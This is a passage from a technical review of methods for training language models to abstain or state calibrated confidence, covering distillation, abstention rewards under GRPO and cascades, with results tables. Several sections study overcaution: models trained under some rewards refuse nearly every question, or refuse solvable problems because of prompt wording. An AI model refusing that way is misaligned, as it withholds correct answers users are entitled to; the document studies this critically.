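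The two losses differ even more in how hard they push the student towards refusing. This push is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the student's log-odds of refusing, ln(q/(1−q)), where q is the student's probability of refusing and p is the teacher's. Putting the teacher first gives p − q, or 0.28. Putting the student first gives q(1−q) times the gap between the two models' log-odds, which is 0.0196 × 3.04, or about 0.06. This second push is nearly five times weaker, and it shrinks towards zero as the student refuses less often.

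Many models almost never refuse unless prompted to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gave three OpenAI models 100 questions without the context needed to answer them, so abstaining was always correct and a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Without an instruction to abstain, none of the models did. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62% of the time. For a teacher that refuses 62% of the time and a student that refuses 0.1% of the time, the two slopes are 0.62 and 0.007.

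The student also writes the training text, so only 2 in 100 of its responses to the composer question will be refusals, compared with 30 in 100 if the teacher wrote them. OPCD compares 256 candidate tokens at each position, so it can train the opening "I" even when the student doesn't produce it. But it trains the rest of a refusal, such as advice on where to find the date, only in those two responses.

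Both losses reach their minimum when the student refuses 30% of the time, so enough training could bring OPCD there too. The choice of loss still matters if training is short, and Ye's runs lasted only 50 steps. It also matters if the student can't distinguish questions that the teacher treats differently. Suppose two composer questions look the same to the student, but the teacher refuses one 60% of the time and the other 1% of the time. With the teacher first, the loss is lowest when the student refuses both at the average probability, about 30%. Putting the student first averages the log-odds instead, which gives a refusal rate of only 11%. That rate would be above the average probability if the teacher refused one question almost always and the other about half the time.

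On-policy training has an advantage for models that reason before answering. They refuse after reasoning, so the decision to refuse should depend on the reasoning the student itself writes. The original method would train the student to refuse after reasoning written by the teacher. A developer could start with teacher-written responses until the student refuses often enough, then switch to OPCD.

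The closest experiment is in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained small student models to answer reading questions or abstain. It used SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some passages don't contain the answer. The students wrote the text in every version of the experiment, but the versions differed in whether the teacher or the student came first in the loss.

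| Student | Correct abstention, before | Teacher's own rate | After, teacher first | After, student first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.7% | 62.3% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 68.7% |

The Qwen result fits the argument and the Llama result doesn't, but neither is a strong test. The students already abstained often, and at these rates the two slopes are almost equal, so there is no reason to expect a large difference. The teacher and student also saw the same prompt, so there was no prompt to distil.

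Hou and colleagues got the best results by adding a second, weaker teacher and training the student away from tokens that this teacher preferred. The weak teachers abstained correctly only 31% and 9% of the time. The students' rate of correct abstention rose to 71.6% for Qwen and 73.0% for Llama, so a model that abstains badly can apparently still provide a useful training signal.

### Copying a prompt's side effects

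A student that matches its teacher closely will also copy refusals that have little to do with uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examines true-or-false questions with an added "Unknown" option. Models often chose "Unknown" even when they had enough information to answer. Replacing it with a random word such as "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by no more than 6.2 points, because the models then chose the random word.

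When the researchers removed the option and asked again, the models got between 52.5% and 83.4% of these questions right. Guessing true or false would get about half right, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the model knew the answers. The higher figure suggests that the extra option caused many unnecessary refusals. A deployer can't remove the effect of such an option from the weights as easily as they can remove the option from a prompt.

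A prompt's wording can also lead a model to refuse for the wrong reason. Mohamadi and colleagues told models solving logic puzzles to answer "I don't know" if they weren't confident, if the problem seemed too complex, or if they couldn't finish within 4,000 tokens. A student trained on those models' answers might learn to refuse long puzzles even when it is confident. Before distilling a prompted teacher, a developer should therefore check which answers it withholds, as Zong and colleagues did with I-CALM.

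### When the prompt comes back

A company that deploys a distilled model may add its own prompt, which may well repeat instructions the model has already absorbed. In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *When Context Returns* that this often makes the model worse. They ran on-policy distillation in 14 configurations of models and tasks, including the medical, safety, maths and game tasks from Ye's work, and tested each student with and without the original prompt. In 8 of the 14, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

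The table shows some of the results, averaged over the last three saved versions of each model. "Reversed" is the share of questions answered correctly without the prompt that the student got wrong with it.

| Model and task | Before training, with prompt | After, no prompt | After, with prompt | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 79.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 10.8% |
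| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical | 61.4% | 58.9% | 63.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, Frozen Lake | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% | 41.2% |

Of the 14 configurations, four lost between 9 and 18 points when the prompt was restored, five lost about 2 points or less, and five gained. Wang and colleagues interpret a gain as a sign that the student hadn't fully absorbed the prompt.

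Some of the reversals are probably due to chance. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, the model played each game once with the prompt and once without. It used random sampling, so two runs without the prompt would also have differed on some games. On the medical questions, the model always chose its most probable token, so the prompt must have caused the reversals there.

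Wang's team proposes that the damage occurs because the loss trains the student only without the prompt. Training changes weights that the model also uses when the prompt is present, and nothing in the loss controls how the model behaves with the prompt. This explains why the damage can happen but not why it happens so often. The effects of training and prompting may add up, so that a model trained to follow an instruction follows it too strongly when given it again. For an abstention prompt, that would mean too many refusals, but none of the 14 configurations tested this.

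Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

L = L(distillation) + β · KL( student(· | x) ‖ student(· | c, x) )

The new term penalises differences between the student's responses with and without the prompt. It treats the student's behaviour without the prompt as fixed, so only the prompted behaviour changes. Most of the experiments used a β of 0.5, and the term adds one forward pass per training step.

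Anchoring reduced the share of reversed answers in 12 of the 14 configurations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points, with three game settings accounting for about two thirds of the total reduction. The average reduction on the eight medical and safety settings was 4.9 points. For Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%.

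Harm increased slightly in one maths setting, and rose from 5.6% to 13.3% when a small Qwen model learned Frozen Lake from a larger one. In Frozen Lake, the prompt was still helping the student, which won 86.5% of games with it and 73.4% without it. Anchoring pulled the prompted behaviour towards the weaker unprompted behaviour, and the win rate with the prompt fell to 70.1%. All these results come from one training run per configuration.

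A more obvious remedy is to train the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. When the researchers tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% early in training before recovering, and accuracy without the prompt improved more slowly than under any other method they tested.

Anchoring also limits how much the restored prompt can change a refusal rate. If D is the average divergence in the new term, the prompt can change the probability of any outcome, including a refusal, by at most √(D/2) on average. When D is 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. But a deployer may want a prompt to change the refusal rate. After anchored training on "decline if you are less than 70% sure", changing the threshold to 90% might also have little effect, since the new prompt differs by only one number. Nobody seems to have tested this.

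### Distilling a debate between agents

Multi-agent debate is a more elaborate scaffold than a prompt. Several copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's reasoning and revise their answers over multiple rounds. Disagreement that remains at the end could signal uncertainty, much like disagreement between the ten samples in the composer example.

Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, train a single model to reason like such a group. In the main experiments, five copies of a large model, such as Qwen3 32B, debate each training question. A program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the correct answer and favours cases where an agent first made a mistake and then corrected it. The researchers used this reasoning in three ways:

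- They fine-tuned the student on the successful reasoning and the final answer.
- They had another model pick out up to three different correct lines of reasoning per question, and fine-tuned the student on all of them.
- They trained a reward model to score individual steps, giving higher scores to those that agreed with the group's consensus. The student then learned by reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question.

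AgentArk raised the student's accuracy by 4.8% on average, slightly less than running the debate did. The gain was larger on maths than on medical questions, which depend more on remembered facts. The step-scoring version was the most consistent of the three.

The student seems to check its work more. Another language model rated how well responses verified their intermediate steps, and the average rating rose from 2.41 to 4.07 with the step-scoring version. In the paper's example, though, the trained student reached the right answer without the original model's repeated self-corrections.

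The student has no obvious way to learn about disagreements the agents left unresolved. Suppose three agents finish with 1874 for the composer, two finish with 1847, and the correct answer is 1874. The filter keeps only the reasoning that led to 1874, so the training target contains no record of the vote. If all five agents are wrong, the filter leaves no correct reasoning to train on. The step-scoring version also rewards agreement with the majority.

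Cacioli's planned Gemma run had a similar filter, and the trained model was nearly always at maximum confidence. AgentArk doesn't train stated confidence, so its students may not change in that way, but its main results cover accuracy, not calibration.

A developer could keep the disagreement by writing the vote into the target, as FUT does with agreement between samples. First-round votes would probably be better, because agents tend to converge after reading each other's answers. Luo and colleagues also distilled self-consistency, which samples several answers and keeps the most common one. This is the ten-sample program without its threshold, and the same filtering would lose the 60% that made the program decline.

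### When the teacher has seen the solution

A prompt like I-CALM contains no facts about composers, so the teacher and student have the same information about them. In many recent uses of on-policy distillation, however, the teacher's prompt contains the solution to the problem. The teacher then tends to express little uncertainty, and the student learns to sound equally sure without having the solution.

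In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much doubt disappears. They gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model different amounts of help on 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

| What the model saw | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per response |
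|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and a response written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Problem and full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, responses were about one-seventh as long and had about 1/21 as many doubt words, so doubt words were about a third as frequent in the text that remained.

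The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of this kind. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without help lowered accuracy only to 51.0%, so the training itself wasn't the main problem. On-policy distillation from a teacher that had the full solution also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, by about 40%.

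An earlier study by the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), instead instructed models to "proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps". The team then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct responses it had produced. This is the original form of context distillation, applied to a prompt that suppresses uncertainty.

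| Model | AIME 2024, before | After | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4 → 2 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 5 → 1 |
| Qwen3 14B Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 5 → 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15 → 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 24 → 13 |

With only 30 problems, two or three fewer correct answers could easily be chance. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 11 fewer correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the size of the drop is uncertain. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 14 to 59 percentage points for that drop. All five models got worse, which also makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

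Whether the missing doubt caused the loss is less clear, because a response without hesitation may also leave out checks and alternative approaches. The later study tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning and penalising the ten doubt words, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with distillation. The earlier study found that inserting a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" into failed attempts led to a correct answer in about 15% of cases. Both results suggest that expressing doubt helps the model find its mistakes.

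When four reasoning models questioned a step without finding an explicit error, their reasoning was wrong only 24% of the time on average. Such doubts can still be useful during a maths problem, because rechecking a correct step takes little work. A hedge shown to the user would be much less useful if it were wrong three times out of four. These experiments also measured accuracy, not abstention, so they don't show that a model that has stopped writing "wait" will also stop saying "I don't know".

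Training a model to express less doubt doesn't always hurt its accuracy. On a set of chemistry questions, distillation from an informed teacher produced shorter responses, fewer expressions of doubt and higher accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning. Kim's team point out that the training and test questions share the same six types, so the model can learn a procedure for each. The maths training set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems are new. The two sets also differ in subject, but the team found a similar pattern within maths when they varied the number of training problems. Distillation learned quickly from up to 128 problems but fell behind reinforcement learning at 512.

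In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence that a model states after its answer. A teacher that has seen the solution is almost certain of it, so matching the teacher at the confidence tokens trains the student to report near certainty. In experiments with Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons. On science questions, one distillation method raised Qwen's average confidence from 90% to 97%.

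Distillation raised accuracy more than confidence, though the paper says it traps models in overconfidence. Qwen's accuracy on those questions rose from 31% to 49%, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. The gap also shrank in the other seven comparisons, sometimes only slightly. The distilled models were still badly overconfident, though less so by this measure than before distillation.

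The proposed remedy, CaOPD, separates the answer from the confidence. The student attempts each training question several times, and a program checks the attempts against the answer key. The fraction of correct attempts then replaces the confidence number in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt. The teacher still guides the reasoning, but the confidence target reflects how often the student succeeds without seeing the solution.

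After CaOPD, Qwen's average confidence on the science questions was 38% and its accuracy was 50%, so it had become somewhat underconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than with ordinary distillation in all eight comparisons, although OLMo was still overconfident by up to 23 points.

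## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstaining

Fine-tuning and distillation train a model to copy something, such as a labelled response or a teacher's probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, so the developer has to decide how many points "I don't know" should earn.

Most tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep inventing answers. If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a model with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a stranger's birthday will score better on average if it names a date. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way. The tenth gives partial credit for abstaining, but may score it lower than a passable answer that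 contains invented details.

The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much guessing the benchmarks cause. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, scoring affects guessing more directly, because the reward is usually the same 1-or-0 score.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the existing benchmarks instead of adding new ones. Each question would include a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t sure. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. They hope a single model could then do best at every target, which they call behavioural calibration. An examiner can test for this by comparing right and wrong answers across targets, without asking the model for a confidence number.

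### From the reward to the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns r. A model with probability p of being right should answer when

p − L(1 − p) > r

which rearranges to

p > (L + r) / (1 + L)

With r = 0, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. (Kalai's paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) Rewarding abstention also raises the threshold. With L = 1, a reward of 0.3 for abstaining raises it from 50% to 65%, and a penalty of 0.25 for abstaining lowers it to 37.5%. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is r.

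TruthRL, a method that Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold above which answering is better than abstaining at a 50% chance of being correct, for every question. It proposes an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the model's success rate on that question. Answering is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold is still 50%. The new reward doubles the difference in value between answering and abstaining, which makes the training signal stronger on very easy and very hard questions.

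### Eight attempts at one question

The formula gives the best policy for a model that knows p. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these experiments, never calculates p. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Some versions, including the one Mohamadi and colleagues used, leave out the division.

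Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the composer question. Four give the right year, three give a wrong one, and one is "I don't know". Without the division, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Advantage, penalty of 1 | Advantage, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right year (four attempts) | +0.875 | +1.625 |
| Wrong year (three attempts) | −1.125 | −2.375 |
| "I don't know" (one attempt) | −0.125 | +0.625 |

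Four of the seven answers (57%) were right. That is above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1, so training with that penalty makes the refusal less likely, but it is below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3, which makes the refusal more likely. With either penalty, training also makes the right year more likely, so the model learns the date as well as when to refuse.

If the model never abstains, the group contains no refusal to reinforce. Lowering the probability of wrong years will mostly shift probability to other years rather than to abstaining. If all eight attempts are wrong, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from a question it should have refused.

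Jha, Mahajan and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026). They trained Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model, on competition maths problems. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems even though the prompt allowed it to. At that rate, eight attempts at each of 8,000 training problems would include about 19 abstentions. After reinforcement learning, the model got 66% of the problems right, up from 46%, but never abstained.

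The researchers blame a lack of exploration. Their reward may have contributed, because it deducted 0.25 points for abstaining, which made abstaining worthwhile only when the chance of answering correctly was below 37.5%. They also tried fine-tuning the model first on data with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", which gave the reinforcement learning algorithm some abstentions to work with. After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of problems, but only 57% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 66% for the model that answered everything.

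### Training a model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation uses this kind of reward, with 0 for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5 4B for each of five penalties, on problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. They tested each copy 16 times on each of 2,538 other problems.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
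|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right ones by less than one percentage point. Part of the drop in wrong answers came from unreadable answers, which count as wrong and fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was a much worse trade, losing nearly eight right answers for each wrong one avoided. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does only five times as much. All these figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the team used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

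To check whether the models refused the right problems, the researchers looked at how often the model trained without a penalty solved them. It solved only 34% of the 154 problems that the penalty-1 model usually refused, compared with 88.5% of all problems. It solved 75% of the 878 problems that the penalty-10 model usually refused. Refusing those problems fits the reward, since 75% is below the 91% threshold, but it withholds correct answers to about 660 of them.

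The team also trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The paper's overall results for these puzzles are hard to use because two captions conflict. One reports wrong answers below 2% for every penalty of 1 or more, and the other reports 10–15% for penalties of 10 and above. The models' reasoning is more informative. In a sample of 44 refusals, 59% were explained by time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long", and only 14% followed reasoning that had reached a contradiction or other dead end. The penalty-10 model always refused two puzzles that the no-penalty model solved more than 85% of the time. The prompt instructed the models to refuse puzzles that seemed too complex, so some of these refusals may reflect the length of the work more than doubt about the answer.

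### Passing refused questions on

A refusal can also send the question to another model, which Mohamadi and colleagues call cascading. A program tries the penalty-10 model first. If that model refuses, the program tries the penalty-5 model, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty. The table is calculated from their results for cascades of different lengths on the maths problems.

| Model that answered | Share of all questions | Right, among these |
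|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 | 66% | 96% |
| Penalty 5 | 22% | 88% |
| Penalty 2 | 5% | 83% |
| Penalty 1 | 2% | 75% |
| No penalty | 5% | 32% |

The stage at which the cascade answers a question gives a five-level confidence score, which a user might find more helpful than the answer alone. The cascade improves accuracy less. It got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 calls per question, compared with 88.5% for one call to the no-penalty model and 90.2% for a majority vote over four of that model's answers. If the cascade stops after the penalty-1 model, it gets 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, close to the penalty-1 model's 87.6% and 6.3% on its own. The developer also has to train and run five models and connect them with a program, so the cascade brings back a scaffold.

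Self-cascading is a simpler method that queries the same model repeatedly until it answers. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts cut the penalty-1 model's refusals from 19.5% to 0.5%, while raising its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and its wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. Repeated attempts may follow different lines of reasoning on a puzzle, but usually won't when the model is recalling a fact such as a composer's date. Asking again for such a fact would probably just recover the guess that the model was trained to withhold.

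### Learning to refuse everything

Under some rewards, refusing nearly every question is close to the best a model can do. Mohamadi's team trained Qwen3 1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got 50% right. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it answered 54%, 21% and 7% of the questions, and got 59%, 76% and 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it refused 99.6%. At that penalty, answering is better than refusing only when the model is more than 91% likely to be right, and none of the other versions was right that often on the questions it answered.

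Jha and colleagues used the same questions with a fixed penalty of 1 and varied the reward for abstaining. Each cell lists the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
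| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite, which gets 47% right when it has to answer every question, refused everything once the threshold reached 65%. It lost little by doing so, because refusing everything earns 0.30 points per question under the 0.3 reward, and the version trained with a reward of 0 would have averaged about 0.32. Qwen3, which gets 67.5% right when it has to answer, kept answering more than half of the questions.

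The paper says that moderate rewards consistently reduce wrong answers, but Qwen3's results don't support this. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3 got 65% of answers right and 27% wrong when the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. Training with a reward of 0 left wrong answers at 27% and lowered right answers to 56%. Only the 0.3 reward clearly reduced errors. The test set had about 100 questions, so a ten-point difference could be partly due to chance.

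Search agents can collapse into refusing even when answering would have earned far more. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed reward. They started reinforcement learning either from the ordinary model or from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

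| Reward for refusing | Ordinary start: right | Refused | Fine-tuned start: right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | Not given | Not given |
| 0.20 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.80 | Not given | Not given | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Since a wrong answer carries no penalty, the agent should answer whenever its chance of success exceeds the reward for refusing. With a reward of 0.05, that threshold is 5%. An agent that learned to search would average about 0.49 points, nearly ten times what it gets for refusing everything. But an agent that hasn't yet learned to search may well succeed less than 5% of the time, so refusing would give it a higher average reward at that stage.

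GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably makes this worse. The agent made 16 attempts at each question. If 15 are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal's advantage is 3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1, because the division cancels the size of the reward. The size matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts on 44% of questions, and on those a single refusal gets the largest possible advantage.

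Once the agent refuses 99.9% of the time, about 98% of groups contain only refusals, which all have an advantage of zero. The agent then has almost no chance to discover that searching would earn more reward. Granite had the same difficulty on the maths problems, except that its samples lacked abstentions instead of attempts to answer. The fine-tuned agent avoided getting stuck on refusals because it already produced enough right answers.

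Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had equally unpredictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data and refusals earned no special reward, the agent that started from the ordinary model refused 52% of test questions, and the one that started from the fine-tuned model refused 2%.

Zhang and colleagues propose a refusal reward with two parts. For the first, they estimate the success rate p on each question of a version of the agent trained without refusals, and set the reward to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward for refusing is 0.37 on a question with a 10% success rate and 0.10 on one with a 60% success rate. If the agent's success rate is still p, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when p is above about 25%.

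The second part compares the refusal rate in each training batch with the rate these estimates predict, and lowers the reward if the agent refuses too often. If the agent refuses everything, the reward falls to −1. A wrong answer still gets 0, so any attempt to answer has a positive advantage. This penalty is probably what prevents the collapse, because the first part alone gives a reward of more than 0.05 for refusing a hard question.

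With γ = 0.2, the agent that started from the ordinary model got 45.9% of questions right and refused 24.6%. The fine-tuned agent got 52.9% right and 27.9% wrong, and refused 19.2%. With a fixed reward of 0.20, the share of wrong answers was almost the same (27.3%), but the share of right answers was only 48.8%, about four points lower than with the new reward. The results depend on γ. With γ = 1, the agent that started from the ordinary model refused 36% of questions and got only 47.5% of its answers right, compared with 50% when it refused almost none.

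### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

These rewards treat every refusal alike, but *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model to refuse questions that can't be answered from the information given, and to say why. One example question gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A useful refusal would point out that y is undefined.

They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3 and drawn from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that call for abstention. They then used GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On the unanswerable problems, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if a small checking model judged that the explanation matched a reference. On answerable problems, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and a refusal earned −1.

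When the model classifies a problem as answerable, even a hopeless guess scores higher than a refusal. The reward therefore trains it to point out that a problem leaves a variable undefined, but not to abstain when a problem is too hard for it or when it hasn't learned a fact such as a composer's date.

It also makes the expected reward for refusing depend on whether the model can explain the refusal. Suppose the model would solve a problem 60% of the time if it were answerable. If the model can name the missing information, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once the model is 62% sure that the problem is unanswerable. If it can't, it has to be 84% sure.

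The table shows results on a test set with both kinds of question. The last column counts refusals with a correct explanation.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Prompt with five worked examples | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
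| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both, no penalty for wrong refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse but hardly taught it to explain what was missing. This fits how GRPO works, because it reinforces responses the model already produces, and the original model refused some questions but almost never named the missing information. Fine-tuning taught the model to give explanations, and reinforcement learning then made them more common. The extra reward for a correct explanation had a modest effect, since without it the model still gave correct explanations for 50.2% of the unanswerable questions.

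Liang and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true relative to the original model. But a model trained only on answerable questions got 67.5% of them right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 also refuses a fifth of the questions it should answer. A prompt with five examples, one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the improvement in refusals without any training.

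### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers has one confidence threshold for answering. If the training prompts stated different penalties and the rewards matched them, a single model might learn to adjust its threshold to the stated penalty, as Kalai and colleagues hope.

When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this, the stated penalty had only a weak effect on how often the model abstained. They suggest, plausibly, that a model can do fairly well with a single compromise threshold. They drew the penalties at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which average 3.6. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same average reward as if every penalty were 3.6, for which the best threshold is 78% confidence. To do better, it has to learn to use the stated penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 slightly outperformed the one trained on varying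 penalties, which suggests that the variation acted mostly as noise during training.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a method by Wu, Liu and colleagues, which put the threshold in the prompt during reinforcement learning. The model's decisions remained insensitive to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also aims to train one model for any target, and discusses the argument that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty at once. Such a model is attractive because it would decide for itself whether to answer, without a program that compares a confidence score with a threshold.

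Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation, because some models respond to a stated threshold without special training. In one analysis by Kumaran and colleagues, a model with 80% confidence was equally likely to answer or decline when the stated threshold was about 76%, close to the 80% that following the instruction literally would give. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that although large models abstained more as the threshold rose, GPT-4o still declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. So these models adjust in the right direction, but a deployer can't rely on them to abstain as often as the threshold implies. Small models may not even adjust in the right direction. Before any penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the abstention rate of Mohamadi's medical model from 6.6% to 5.9%.

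The other way to keep the threshold adjustable is to have the model state its confidence and to apply the threshold afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their maths models with one trained to do this. At a penalty of 1, the results were close. The confidence model got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong, and the model trained to abstain got 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong. At a penalty of 10, the two had almost the same share of wrong answers, but the confidence model got only 42.7% right, compared with 62.9% for the model trained to abstain.

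Rounding may explain part of that gap. The confidence model abstained on 13% of the problems with a cut-off of 0.83, but on 55% with the cut-off of 0.909 that a penalty of 10 requires. Models tend to write round numbers, and an answer marked 0.9 falls just below 0.909. With the lower cut-off, the confidence model would have scored about 23 points per hundred problems at a penalty of 10, instead of 17. The model trained for the penalty scored 35, so the fixed threshold still had a clear advantage at high penalties in this experiment.

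*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to correct both weaknesses. It rewards confidence scores according to how many questions they let the model answer at a chosen level of risk, and adds a reward for finely graded scores.

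## Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence

When a developer rewards a model for abstaining, the model's confidence affects the reward only by determining whether it answers. If the reward favours answering above 50% confidence, the model has no reason to distinguish an answer that is 55% likely to be right from one that is 95% likely. If the model states its confidence as a number, the developer can reward the accuracy of that number.

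### One reward for the answer and the number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

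R = Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states 60%, it gets 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong.

For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

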